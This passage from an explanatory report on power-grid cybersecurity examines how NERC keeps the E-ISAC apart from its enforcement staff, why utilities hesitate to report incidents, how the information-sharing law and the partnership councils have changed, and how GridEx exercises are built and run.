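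The utility calls the E-ISAC and describes the flaw, the network address the intruder used, the purpose of the server and the missed patch. All of this is Protected Information. E-ISAC staff may warn other companies that intruders are using the flaw, without naming the utility, so those companies can install the patch that day. The grid-monitoring department may also see the report with the utility's name removed. Nobody may tell enforcement staff, who could penalise the utility, about the missed patch.

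The code protects the report but not the underlying facts. The utility still has a record of when it installed each patch, and an auditor from its regional body may ask for it. If she compares that record with the patch's release date, she will find the gap. Information from an audit is not Protected Information, so she can pursue a violation in the usual way. The utility cannot defend itself by saying it already told NERC. The auditor is not allowed to ask the E-ISAC whether anybody exploited the flaw, but the code does not stop her from asking the utility about the server's history.

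Now suppose the intruder moved from the lock server to a system that controls equipment on the grid. The utility would probably have to report this to the E-ISAC and the federal government under CIP-008. The report must describe how the intruder got in, as far as the utility knows. It might not mention the missed patch, but anyone who read which flaw the intruder used could look up when the patch came out. Because the report is mandatory, it is not Protected Information. The 2013 policy still bars E-ISAC staff from pointing out the possible violation to enforcement staff, but an auditor checking whether the utility complied with CIP-008 can ask the utility for the report.

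The utility might also tell the E-ISAC something no rule requires it to report, such as that a manager had postponed the patch to avoid shutting down the locks. That detail would remain protected as long as the utility gave it only to the E-ISAC. During an emergency, a company in this position therefore has to keep track of which facts it has sent under which rule, often to the same E-ISAC staff. In its 2026 guide for members, the E-ISAC says that sharing information with it does not replace any mandatory report. Mandatory reports are rare, however, so most intrusions fall under the rules for voluntary sharing.

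The utility can also report the missed patch to its regional body itself. When NERC and the regional bodies set a penalty, they start from a base amount that depends on the violation's risk and severity, then adjust it for factors such as the company's size and record. Self-reporting counts in the company's favour, as FERC (2020) noted in its order on NERC's performance. A report to the E-ISAC cannot earn this credit, because the people who set the penalty never hear about it.

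Self-reporting may reduce a penalty without removing it. *NERC Case Notes*, the law firm White & Case's summaries of enforcement cases, describes a company that reported two of its own lapses to its regional body. It had not properly tested how a new database affected its security controls, and because of a firewall problem it had no procedure for updating its antivirus software. The regional body decided that neither lapse posed a serious or substantial risk to the grid. The company fixed both but still agreed to pay a penalty, without admitting or denying the violations.

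### Where the separation stops

In the example, the separation keeps enforcement staff from learning of the missed patch through the utility's report, but they can still penalise the utility if they find out another way. There is a good reason not to grant full immunity, since a company that expected to fail an audit could then escape penalties by reporting its lapses to the E-ISAC the week before. But without immunity, a company that asks whether a report could lead to a penalty cannot be told simply that it won't. In its guide, the E-ISAC answers that question by explaining that it is separate from NERC's enforcement functions and does not carry out compliance reviews.

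The code also gives a company little protection if the separation fails. NERC can dismiss an employee who deliberately leaks a report, but the code does not require enforcement staff to drop a case that began with the leak. Criminal courts in the United States often exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, partly to remove the incentive to break the rules. A similar rule in the code would make it pointless for an enforcement officer to ask for a report, but it would also lead to arguments about whether an auditor would have found the missed patch anyway.

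NERC may disclose an attributed report when the law requires it, on the general counsel's advice. The code binds people who work for NERC and the regional bodies, but not courts or FERC. FERC can itself impose penalties for violations of the standards, so a report it lawfully demanded would reach another enforcer. FERC chose not to ask for companies' reports in 2020, but the code could not stop it from asking in another case. Federal statutes also protect some shared security information, independently of NERC's rules.

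Two of the people allowed to see attributed reports have other duties that make their access sensitive. The chief executive runs NERC, including enforcement. He is not allowed to tell enforcement staff what a utility has reported, but he still knows it when he discusses their priorities or budget. The general counsel advises NERC on the law, including which disclosures are legally required, interprets the code, sits on the oversight team and investigates breaches. If a utility accused the general counsel's own office of a leak, the 2020 version of the code named nobody else to investigate.

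Staff who change jobs pose a similar problem. An E-ISAC analyst who moved to the enforcement department would still have to keep old reports secret, but she would remember which utilities had been careless with patches. The code sets no waiting period before such a move and does not bar her from cases involving those companies. If the E-ISAC were moved out of NERC, the two staffs would no longer share a chief executive and general counsel, and job changes between them would be less likely, but an auditor could still read a utility's patch records and a court could still order the E-ISAC to hand over a report.

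## Whether companies share candidly

NERC can separate the E-ISAC from its enforcement staff, but companies may still doubt that reporting is safe. Before sending a report, a company has to weigh what it will get back against the effort, the embarrassment and any remaining risk of a penalty.

### An illustration of the choice

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a report would bring its sender a benefit of 20, in the form of advice and news of similar attacks. Writing the report and risking some damage to the company's reputation would cost 10. There is also a probability, p, that the report will lead to a penalty of 1,000. The company gains by sharing only if:

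20 > 10 + 1,000p

This holds only when p is below 1%. If p is 2%, the expected penalty is 20 and the company loses 10 on average by reporting, so it keeps quiet. Suppose the warning would also save 200 other companies 5 each, or 1,000 in total. The company would still keep quiet, however large those savings were, because it would receive none of them.

Only the extra risk from reporting counts towards p. If an auditor would find a missed patch anyway, telling the E-ISAC about it adds little risk. The company also has to estimate p, and a lawyer who has never seen inside the E-ISAC may guess 2% when the true figure is close to zero. She has a reason to guess high, because her employer may blame her for a penalty but is unlikely to blame her for a warning that other utilities never received.

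The E-ISAC can influence all of these numbers. The separation lowers p, removing names lowers the 10, and giving contributors extra analysis raises the 20. But even if a perfect separation brought p to zero, a company that expected a benefit of only 8 would stay silent, because the remaining drawbacks of reporting would outweigh that benefit.

The risk of reporting also depends on the incident. A utility can freely report a fraudulent email it blocked, because it broke no rule, but it has much more to fear from reporting an intruder who got in through a missed patch. Companies may therefore send many reports while withholding those that reveal their own mistakes, which are often the ones other companies could learn most from. The number of reports is thus a poor measure of candour.

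### Two economic models

Soon after the first ISACs opened, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled how sharing information changes what each company chooses to spend on security. Without sharing, a company keeps spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. With sharing, it also benefits from some of what other companies have spent, so it spends less itself. Its security can improve because it gets the others' knowledge cheaply, but it can get worse if the companies cut their spending too far.

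The model also predicts free-riding, because each company does best by reading the others' information and withholding its own. If they all do this, the sharing breaks down and they spend too little on security overall. Gordon and colleagues concluded that companies need a further incentive to keep sharing.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic. In their model, competing companies set prices and decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share. Sharing can increase demand for their products and reduce price competition. Investment and sharing are "strategic complements", meaning that more of one increases the value of the other. Sharing is most valuable when customers see the companies' products as close substitutes, and large companies gain more from it than small ones.

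Power companies fit the first model better. Most households cannot switch to another company's wires, so a local utility would win few customers by being more secure, and state regulators often set its prices. The free-riding problem is the same as anywhere else, but the CIP standards limit how far a utility can cut its security spending on grid equipment, which makes one of the bad outcomes in the first model less likely.

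Neither model centres on a regulator that might penalise a company for what it shares. A utility has both the ordinary reasons to free-ride and the fear of a penalty. Even if NERC removed that fear completely, the free-riding problem that Gordon and colleagues described would remain.

### What company lawyers advise

Complaints about the fear of penalties predate the Code of Conduct, which NERC adopted in May 2014. Roll Call's *Power Grid Needs Better Protection from Cyber Attack* reports that a 2014 study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found power companies reluctant to share information with one another. They feared giving away commercial secrets and being accused of breaking the cybersecurity rules or antitrust law.

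The worry persisted four years later. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid monitor gambles on more utility information-sharing*, reported that the E-ISAC was inviting security staff from public power companies to its Washington office to show them how the separation worked. Michael Fish of the Salt River Project, a large Arizona utility, said he had no trust issues himself but thought others would be more comfortable once they understood the arrangement. Patrick Miller, a security consultant, said that "what's volunteered is very little".

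The most direct evidence comes from *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery, 2023), written for the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to develop a national approach to cyber defence. Interviewees from government and industry said that in-house lawyers occasionally advise power companies not to share certain information with the E-ISAC. The lawyers fear liability because the E-ISAC is part of NERC, which FERC oversees.

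In reply, NERC cited its code and the barriers between the E-ISAC and the rest of NERC. A spokesperson told Utility Dive that this process had worked "effectively and without fail". The security consultant Tom Alrich told the same publication that the concerns were overblown. He noted that NERC had built a physical wall through its Washington office, but said it did not seem to have reassured the lawyers.

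NERC and its critics may both be right. NERC was responding to the charge that reports leak, while Brooks and colleagues had found that companies fear they might. A company that overestimates the chance of a leak will stay silent however well the separation works, and outsiders also can't easily check NERC's statement. The lawyers could reasonably worry even if they trusted every E-ISAC analyst, because a court or FERC could still demand a report.

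The 2023 finding does not show how common the problem is, because Brooks and colleagues gave no number of companies or withheld reports, and "on occasion" could mean one lawyer in fifty or half of them. Citing industry experts, they also called the E-ISAC one of the best ISACs. A useful anonymous survey would ask security staff whether they had decided against reporting an incident in the past year, and why. If most said they had no time, changes to the separation would make little difference.

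### Whether to move the E-ISAC out of NERC

In 2018 Miller proposed taking the E-ISAC out of NERC entirely. He suggested copying the confidential reporting system of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation. NASA runs that system, so pilots report their mistakes to people who do not work for the regulator. If the E-ISAC were independent in the same way, a lawyer would no longer have to trust a code of conduct within one organisation.

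Brooks and colleagues warned that if the E-ISAC moved, it would probably lose key funding and the relationships its services depend on. General membership of the E-ISAC is free, but most other ISACs charge, including the one for oil and natural gas. If an independent E-ISAC had to charge too, some small utilities would probably leave, and small utilities are the least able to investigate an intrusion by themselves. In the illustration, a move that lowered p might also lower the benefit below 20.

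NERC could in principle keep collecting the fees and pay an outside body to run the centre, though FERC would presumably have to agree. This arrangement would protect the funding but not necessarily the relationships.

Another possible home is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Ron Fabela of the security firm Xona Systems told Utility Dive that CISA "could be a natural fit" and might calm fears about compliance. But he warned that federal agencies lag behind private companies in making and carrying out policy in this area.

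Recent events have weakened the case for CISA. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat intelligence, said CISA had been sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on lower federal staffing and spending on cybersecurity. The White House had asked for deeper cuts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Canadian utilities might also hesitate to disclose their weaknesses to a US security agency.

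Government agencies do not always pass information to one another, either. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company told the FBI, but CISA officials testified that the FBI did not tell them for several hours. Colonial did not contact CISA, and CISA's acting director doubted that the company ever would have, according to Brooks and colleagues.

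On this evidence, NERC remains a reasonable home for the E-ISAC. The known harm from keeping it there is that some lawyers sometimes advise companies not to share information, while moving it would put its funding at risk. As an easier first step, NERC could let an outside auditor test the E-ISAC's separation from NERC's enforcement staff and publish the results, so that sceptical lawyers wouldn't have to rely on NERC's word.

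### Why the mandatory counts are so low

If companies will not volunteer reports, a regulator can demand them. In the illustration, a company facing a 2% risk of a penalty expects to lose 10 by reporting. If the regulator also imposes a penalty of 1,000 for silence, the company will report as long as it thinks the chance of being caught is above 1%. But the regulator has to discover the unreported incident, which is hardest when a careful intruder has done no visible damage.

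NERC's main rule of this kind is CIP-008. NERC's *Joint Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which it sent to CISA in November 2022, describe the current version. The rule covers computer systems that help run higher-risk power plants, transmission equipment and control centres, and companies have to report two types of event:

- A reportable incident disrupts operations, breaks through the electronic boundary around these systems, or compromises the systems that control or monitor access to them. The company must send a first report within one hour of deciding that an incident qualifies.
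- An attempt to compromise one of these systems does not have to succeed. The company must report it by the end of the day after it decides that there was an attempt.

A company must report the effect on operations, the method of attack and how far the intruder got, if it knows them. It has seven days to report anything new it learns. A different standard covers lower-risk equipment and requires companies to report successful attacks but not attempts.

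Before 2021, companies had to report only incidents that affected operations, and they sent very few reports. FERC feared that the industry was missing signs of new threats, so in 2018 it ordered NERC to widen the rule. The new rule, which also covers attempted attacks, took effect in January 2021 but made little difference. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) lists two reports in 2021, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024. None of the 16 concerned a successful attack of the reportable kind. RTO Insider puts the total for 2025 at one.

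Seventeen reports in five years is very few for an industry that foreign governments are known to target. The rule itself could account for much of the low count, so the count alone doesn't show that companies are hiding incidents.

First, CIP-008 leaves out most of the places where intrusions happen, including ordinary business networks, such as an accounting system with no connection to the control systems. A company could find a foreign intruder reading its executives' email and not have to report it. The login with a retired engineer's password would probably fall outside the rule too, unless it gave access to systems that run the grid. Utilities also put their strongest defences around control systems, so fewer intruders probably reach them.

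Second, each company decides what counts as an attempt. NERC left the term undefined because activity that looks suspicious on one network may be normal on another. When the new rule brought in so few reports, NERC examined how 25 companies applied it. It found that the standard allowed subjective criteria and that most companies' procedures left some of the decision to staff. Two utilities could therefore classify the same activity differently and both comply with the rule.

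The three reports from 2024 show how minor a qualifying incident can be. None of the attackers got into a system that runs the grid. One company received 20 alerts about failed logins to a system that protected grid equipment. The attempts came from addresses in Wyoming and Florida and used the same username, so the company suspected a single attacker. Another company reported two waves of failed logins about a month apart, and the second locked about 20 staff out of their accounts and kept the IT help desk busy. The third saw a foreign address scan its control network before the firewall blocked it.

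Failed logins and scans are common on systems connected to the internet, so it is hard to believe that only three companies in North America saw anything like this in a year. Others probably saw similar activity and decided it was routine. That may have been sensible, since reporting every scan would overwhelm the E-ISAC with trivial reports, but it means the count largely reflects what companies consider worth reporting.

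Older figures also show how much incident counts depend on definitions. In early 2018, FERC officials had seen no cyber incidents on the US grid for two years, and the Department of Energy had recorded eight since 2015. Sobczak reported that the Department of Homeland Security was counting dozens a year across the whole energy sector. Homeland Security was counting a wider range of companies and events, but companies may also have been more willing to report to it because it promised to keep them anonymous and to protect their reports from public-records requests.

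None of this proves that companies are candid, because NERC would see a low count whether they were hiding incidents or had none to report. Bill Lawrence, then head of the E-ISAC, warned in 2018 that the rule could even encourage companies not to investigate. The reporting deadline starts only when a company decides that an event qualifies, so a company that never looks closely at a strange login never has to report it.

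NERC has been trying to set a clearer threshold for when companies must report attempted attacks. In 2022 it expected to send FERC a revised standard by the end of 2023, but its drafting team was still working on it in March 2025. If the new threshold produces more reports, the increase will not mean that attacks have become more common or companies more honest.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will also require companies in many sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Colonial Pipeline had no such obligation when criminals attacked it. NERC advised CISA that defining a reportable incident to include every fraudulent email would flood the agency with reports, and that leaving too much to companies' judgement would make the reports inconsistent. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and the White House had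 been reviewing the text since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

Even a good mandatory reporting rule would not replace voluntary sharing. Under such a rule, a company tells the government about an incident after it has happened, often only once, and can comply by sending only the required facts. Voluntary sharing lets participants exchange small clues before anyone knows whether they matter.

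### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

NERC's enforcement staff are only one source of legal risk. A company that shares threat information might also face a lawsuit, an accusation of colluding with competitors, or a journalist's request for documents it gave the government. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks. The law is often called CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA.

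The Act lets private companies share information about cyber threats and defences with one another and with the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that follow the rules are protected from antitrust claims and from liability for the sharing itself, and the information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explained in March that governments also may not use information shared with federal agencies against a company in regulatory proceedings. In return, companies must remove personal details from what they share.

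These protections clearly cover threat information, such as a hostile network address or the method an intruder used. They less clearly cover a manager's reasons for postponing a patch, though another company might learn more from those reasons. NERC is also a private body, so limits on how governments may use information do not replace the separation between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff.

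Legal protection also does little about free-riding. The Department of Homeland Security runs a voluntary program under the Act through which computer systems send each other technical signs of attack. Companies can contribute, but most of the information comes from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has struggled to renew it. The table shows what has happened since it first expired.

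| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| To 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| To 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| To 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

In early December 2026 the Act was in force but days from expiring again. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House of Representatives had put a ten-year extension into its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, would accept a long extension only with new limits on federal pressure over online speech. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to keep the House's extension. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups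 urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that utilities were among the industries seeking protection through 2035.

Lawyers may disagree about how the lapses affected companies' legal protection. Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the extension of early 2026 as retroactive to 30 September 2025, which suggests that companies were later protected for what they had shared during the lapses. But a lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to approve a report had to assume that Congress might never restore the Act.

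The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protections matter. On the first day, NERC said that the E-ISAC, as a private body, was operating as usual, but acknowledged that the Act had given utilities important protections when they shared with the government (*Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2025). In May, CNAS (2026) found that sharing elsewhere had slowed but not collapsed. The chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC saw less willingness to share critical information with the government, and software companies were consulting lawyers more often before they shared.

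Daniel told Roll Call a year after the first lapse that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have deterred organisations that had not yet begun to share. That would fit the other accounts, since a company that already shares can carry on for a few weeks, while a newcomer has to persuade its lawyers first. But these are impressions from people who work in information sharing, and none of them gives a count. Companies also had reason to expect a renewal, so the lapses do not show what would happen if the Act expired for good.

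Congress may also need to update the Act, which does not mention AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, thought uncertainty about liability was making companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. Daniel believed the existing definitions could cover much of what companies needed to share about AI, but he wanted Congress to make this explicit.

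### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

Companies also share information in meetings with officials. From 2006, many of these meetings took place under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework run by the Department of Homeland Security. Each sector had a council of companies and a matching council of government agencies. A federal law normally requires advisory committees to meet in public and keep public records, but CIPAC's meetings were exempt. This meant a utility executive could tell officials about a weakness without revealing it to potential attackers.

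The Department of Homeland Security abruptly ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. Many infrastructure companies lost threat intelligence and federal support they had relied on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The E-ISAC could still receive and circulate reports without CIPAC. The greater loss was a protected setting where companies and several agencies could discuss what the reports meant. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections had been critical to open dialogue, Paubox reported.

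A replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived in July 2026. Like its predecessor, it is exempt from the law on advisory committees, so it restores the private meetings. It adds councils for regions and for industries that serve several sectors, such as cloud computing and data centres. This structure would be better suited than the old one to an attack on a cloud company that hosts software for both hospitals and utilities.

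However, companies have less control over the new councils than they had under CIPAC, when the industry councils largely organised and governed themselves. CISA now approves the councils, their leaders and their members, and its director can appoint more people, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains. Closer control could make the councils more consistent, but an executive may speak less freely in a group whose membership the government controls. The founding notice also left many detailed rules, including those on meetings and records, for later.

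It is less clear whether ANCHOR-CI restores the legal protection that Lotto described. In WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, Jennifer Lyn Walker, who directs the organisation's cyber defence, found the new system "concerning without the liability protections", though she hoped it would revive the old cooperation. The 2015 Act may cover some of what companies say in these meetings, but only while Congress keeps renewing it. A utility's lawyer who was already cautious about the E-ISAC would have good reason to wait for the detailed rules before letting an executive speak openly.

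## How a GridEx exercise is built and run

The attack in an exercise is imaginary, so a utility can tell the E-ISAC, its neighbours and the police that its control room has been attacked without having to admit a mistake, as it might after a real intrusion. Its staff also practise making these reports before they have to make them for real.

GridEx has two parts. In distributed play, which lasts two days, each organisation runs its own version of a common scenario, and staff respond from their usual workplaces. In the executive tabletop, industry and government leaders talk through a crisis together. In 2015 the tabletop lasted six hours and took place during the second day of distributed play. In 2025 it took place on 20 November, after distributed play on the 18th and 19th.

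Participants in the two parts practice different kinds of decisions. Most people in distributed play carry out plans their companies have already written. They find out whether the phone numbers in the plan still work, and whether the security team remembers to tell the control room what it has discovered. The executives would learn little from two days of handling alarms, so they discuss problems that no company's plan can settle and that control-room operators have no authority to decide, such as which customers should get power first when there is not enough for everyone.

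The parts can also use different scenarios. According to NERC's *GridEx III Report* (2016), the planners of the 2015 exercise did not let the grid in distributed play collapse so completely that operators would have to restart it from nothing, because many players would then have had little to do until the power came back. The executives, who had a separate scenario, did discuss how to restore power after a very large outage.

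### Writing the common scenario

Planning for the November 2015 exercise began in December 2014. NERC set up a working group of industry and government specialists in cybersecurity, physical security and grid operations. The group agreed on a story and then turned it into a master scenario events list, which set out more than 80 injects in order. An inject is a piece of simulated news or data that makes players respond, such as an alarm, a call from a security guard or a bulletin about a new software flaw.

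The group divided the story into four stages of four hours each. Players in an earlier exercise had complained that events came too fast for a realistic response, so three of the stages ran in real time. If a crew needed 90 minutes to drive to a substation, the players had to wait that long for its report. The story jumped forward only once, before the last stage, so that players could plausibly have put some defences in place.

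Each organisation could use the common scenario as written or adapt it, and the working group offered a choice of attacks. In some, the attackers infected a website that utility staff often visited, used a tampered software update or exploited a weakness in remote access. Others were physical attacks on power plants and transmission equipment. A utility that owned no power plants could leave out the attacks on them and concentrate on its substations.

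Organisations were limited in what they could change, because they would be talking to one another during the exercise. If one utility decided that saboteurs had destroyed a line it shared with a neighbour, but the line still worked in the neighbour's scenario, their operators would not understand each other. NERC therefore required local changes to fit the common scenario and asked the reliability coordinators to help. These organisations have the highest authority over the day-to-day running of the grid in their areas, and there were 16 of them in 2015. Some held planning meetings so that utilities in their own and neighbouring areas would assume the same damage.

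More than 700 planners led their organisations' efforts in the 2021 exercise, according to NERC. Planners can't be surprised by injects they wrote. This hardly matters at a large utility, but a small one with two security specialists may lose half its cyber team to planning before the exercise starts.

### One inject, from planner to phone call

This invented example follows the method that NERC describes. Suppose the common list includes an inject for the first morning in which an attacker uses a remote connection to disconnect a transmission line. The lead planner at a utility chooses a real line that her operators know well, because it supplies a waterworks. An engineer works out how much of its power would shift to other lines. The planner clears the change with the reliability coordinator, whose players will also need to see that line go out of service. She then writes down what she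 expects her colleagues to do, so she can later compare it with what they did.

On the morning of the exercise, off-shift operators sit in a training room. At 10:20 the planner gives one of them a printed alarm showing that the line has disconnected. He assumes an ordinary fault and says he would try to reconnect it. The planner tells him that the line has come back and disconnected again. He checks the load on the remaining lines, finds one close to its limit, and calls the reliability coordinator.

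The coordinator's player has already had similar calls from two other utilities, and three lost lines in twenty minutes look more like an attack than a fault. She asks all three utilities whether their security staff have seen anything odd. The operator doesn't know, because nobody has told the security staff about the line. He now has to find out whom to call, which may be the most useful part of the morning's exercise.

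The cybersecurity team then gets a second inject, a record showing that someone used a contractor's account to connect to the substation at 10:17. Cutting off remote access for every contractor might stop the intruder, but it would also lock out the people who maintain the equipment, some of whom the utility will need for repairs. Either way, the team reports what it knows to the E-ISAC through the exercise's version of the reporting system. If the E-ISAC's players circulate the contractor's name quickly enough, a fourth utility, whose lines all still work, can close the same contractor's account before its own inject arrives.

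That would be a success, but it would also spoil the planner's script at the fourth utility, where an attack through that account was due at noon. She has to decide on the spot whether to cancel the attack or give the intruder another way in. Cancelling it rewards her colleagues for acting on a warning, but if the attack goes ahead anyway, they may conclude that warnings make no difference.

Players may need to call people who aren't taking part. If the local police have declined to join, someone on the planning team can answer the phone as the police. This lets the exercise continue, but the utility doesn't learn how the real police would respond. Each additional organisation that joins makes the exercise more realistic for the others. The stated aims of the 2025 exercise included practising with state, provincial and local governments, suppliers, and the gas, telecommunications and water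 industries.

### Simulated damage and central control

Players in GridEx say or write what they would do, and the planners tell them the result. No one opens a real breaker or attacks a live control system, because the grid has to keep supplying customers during the exercise and the operators on duty have to keep running it. Disconnecting a real line could start the kind of cascade that the exercise is meant to help prevent.

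A simulated exercise doesn't test real equipment, so utilities need separate engineering tests to find faults in it. In the example, the operator learned whom to call but not whether the breaker would have responded to his command. Planners also have to guess when they are unsure how a damaged system would behave, and an optimistic guess will make the company's plan look better than it is.

Communications are a partial exception, because people can make real calls without endangering the grid. *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025), a registration page from the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, lists among the exercise's aims a review of utilities' primary, alternate, contingency and emergency ways of getting in touch. A control room might use its ordinary phone lines first, then mobile phones, then satellite phones, then radio. Players who try these during the exercise can find real problems,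 such as an uncharged satellite phone.

A central team near Washington, called the exercise control cell, manages distributed play. According to SANS, it also monitors progress and gathers lessons. It cannot direct hundreds of separate training rooms, so local planners make most of the immediate decisions. The cell is most useful for keeping the shared parts of the story synchronized. If the story includes a bulletin about a flaw in a widely used device, every utility needs to receive it at about the same time. Otherwise, players who have not yet seen it will get puzzling calls from those who have.

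Organisations can also take part without playing. In 2015 NERC let them register as observers, who could read all the planning material and use it for their own discussion but did not respond to events or interact with the active players. NERC hoped observers would return as active players. It found that the organisations that gained the most had committed staff from cybersecurity, physical security and operations early in the planning.

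### The executive tabletop

In a tabletop, a facilitator describes a stage of the crisis, and the participants explain what they would do, what they would need from one another and what would stop them. They don't receive injects in training rooms. In 2015 a former utility executive led the discussion among 32 people. They included chief executives from utilities and grid operators in the United States and Canada, federal officials from the White House, the FBI, the National Guard and the departments of energy, homeland security and defence, and representatives of state governments. About 70 others watched and gave feedback.

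Attendance is by invitation. Those at the 2025 tabletop included the president of the American Public Power Association (APPA) and the heads of Nebraska Public Power District, Seattle City Light and the city utility in Roseville, California (APPA, 2025). Utilities of such different sizes would not all cope with a crisis in the same way. A large company may have its own investigators and spare equipment, while a city utility may depend on its neighbours for both.

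The tabletop of GridEx VII, in November 2023, put industry and government leaders through a crisis in four acts.

**The data link between control centres fails.** Grid operators continually send one another readings from their lines and power plants. Without these readings, an operator can still see its own equipment but knows little about neighbouring grids, where the next problem may begin. Staff can read figures to each other over the phone, but only a few at a time. The operator's leaders have to choose between running the system as usual and running it more cautiously, with more power plants on standby and less power flowing between regions. The cautious option costs money every hour, and they have to choose before they know whether a software fault or an attack caused the failure.

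**Attackers hit substations.** The crisis is now clearly deliberate, and there are not enough guards, crews and spare transformers to go round. A company wants to start repairs at once, but the police may not have made the site safe, so its executives have to decide when to send people in. If several companies need the same spare transformer, someone has to decide who gets it. Government leaders have to decide whether to use a power US law has provided since 2015, which lets the energy secretary order emergency measures on the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency. An early declaration might speed up the response, but it might also alarm the public and override operators who understand their systems better.

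**A market operator receives a ransom demand.** In much of North America, an independent market operator takes offers from power plants and decides which will run and at what price. If criminals disable its computers, paying the ransom may not restore them. Power plants can keep running without a market, but someone has to tell them how much to produce and promise to pay them for it. The operator's leaders therefore have to decide whether to pay the ransom and whether to suspend the market, and regulators have to decide which rules they are willing to relax.

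**After a month**, emergency measures that people tolerate for a weekend are much harder to sustain. Crews are tired, spare parts have run out and companies have gone weeks without their normal income. Leaders have to choose who gets power, who goes without, and for how long. Executives had discussed similar problems in 2015. They thought utilities should first supply the power plants and lines needed to restart the grid, and then communications, fuel supplies, water and hospitals. They also considered running the grid in a simpler, less reliable way, and how to keep companies from defaulting on their debts.

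If the facilitator had started with the ransom demand, the leaders could have treated it as one company's problem and spent an hour on whether to pay. By the third act they had already lost data and substations, so closing the market would make an existing shortage harder to manage. The one-month jump stops people from relying on measures that would work for only a few days.

A tabletop discussion cannot test whether the participants' answers are right. A chief executive may sincerely say that his company would have guards at every damaged substation by nightfall, but nobody in the room can check. Distributed play is a slightly harder test, because someone at the company has to call the guard firm or at least look up its number. But the tabletop brings together people who could change a policy the following week and lets them find out early that they disagree.

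### Who has taken part

The table shows how GridEx has grown, shrunk and grown again. Every scenario involves coordinated cyber and physical attacks, so the last column adds detail only where an exercise was distinctive.

| Exercise | Organisations | Individuals | Main scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx 2011 | About 75 | About 400 | Coordinated cyber and physical attacks |
| GridEx II (2013) | 231 | Up to about 3,600 | Coordinated cyber and physical attacks |
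| GridEx III (2015) | 364 | More than 4,400 | Infected website, tampered update or remote access; physical attacks on power plants and transmission equipment |
| GridEx IV (2017) | About 450 | About 6,500 | Coordinated cyber and physical attacks |
| GridEx V (2019) | 526 | More than 7,000 | Coordinated cyber and physical attacks |
| GridEx VI (2021) | – | More than 700 planners, plus players | Attacks on the grid and other critical infrastructure |
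| GridEx VII (2023) | 252 | – | Tabletop: lost data link, substation attacks, ransom demand, conditions a month later |
| GridEx VIII (2025) | More than 370 | – | Attack by a hostile state, with a sporting event, drones and military threats |

The 2013 figures are the 2015 figures minus the increases NERC reported, which were 133 organisations and over 800 individuals. Details of the 2025 scenario come from SANS and from RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*. The ninth exercise is due in 2027, according to APPA (2026).

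The totals are rough. In 2015, many companies involved staff who had not registered with NERC, so more people took part than the table shows. The count of organisations that year included observers as well as active players, and police forces and equipment suppliers as well as utilities. A company that sent 100 people to training rooms for two days counted as one organisation, as did a company that only read the planning documents.

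Between 2019 and 2023 the number of organisations taking part fell by more than half. The COVID-19 pandemic could explain low turnout in 2021, when many offices were still partly empty, but it explains 2023 less well. A change in who registered, or in how NERC counted them, could account for some of the drop. The amount of work involved is probably another reason. After the 2023 exercise, NERC recommended making GridEx easier for different kinds of organisations to join and attracting more Canadians, which suggests it thought some utilities had found the exercise too demanding.

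NERC then made GridEx less demanding, and participation recovered. APPA put the increase in 2025 at 48%. Ball, the head of the E-ISAC, said participation by small and medium-sized utilities had risen by 70% and more Canadian organisations had joined. Kovacs (2025), in *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise*, attributed the overall rise partly to the new ways of taking part.

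APPA, which represents utilities owned by cities and other public bodies, had also tried to recruit members, especially those that rarely get to practise their response plans. Some of them might have joined the full exercise if someone had asked. Even with the new options and APPA's recruiting, the 2025 total was well below that of 2019.

Small utilities are worth the effort to recruit because attackers target them too. Kovacs noted that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that CRISP had detected early, broke into a small public utility in Massachusetts and stayed for 300 days. A utility that small is unlikely to have a team that has practised removing an intruder.

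### Kits for small utilities

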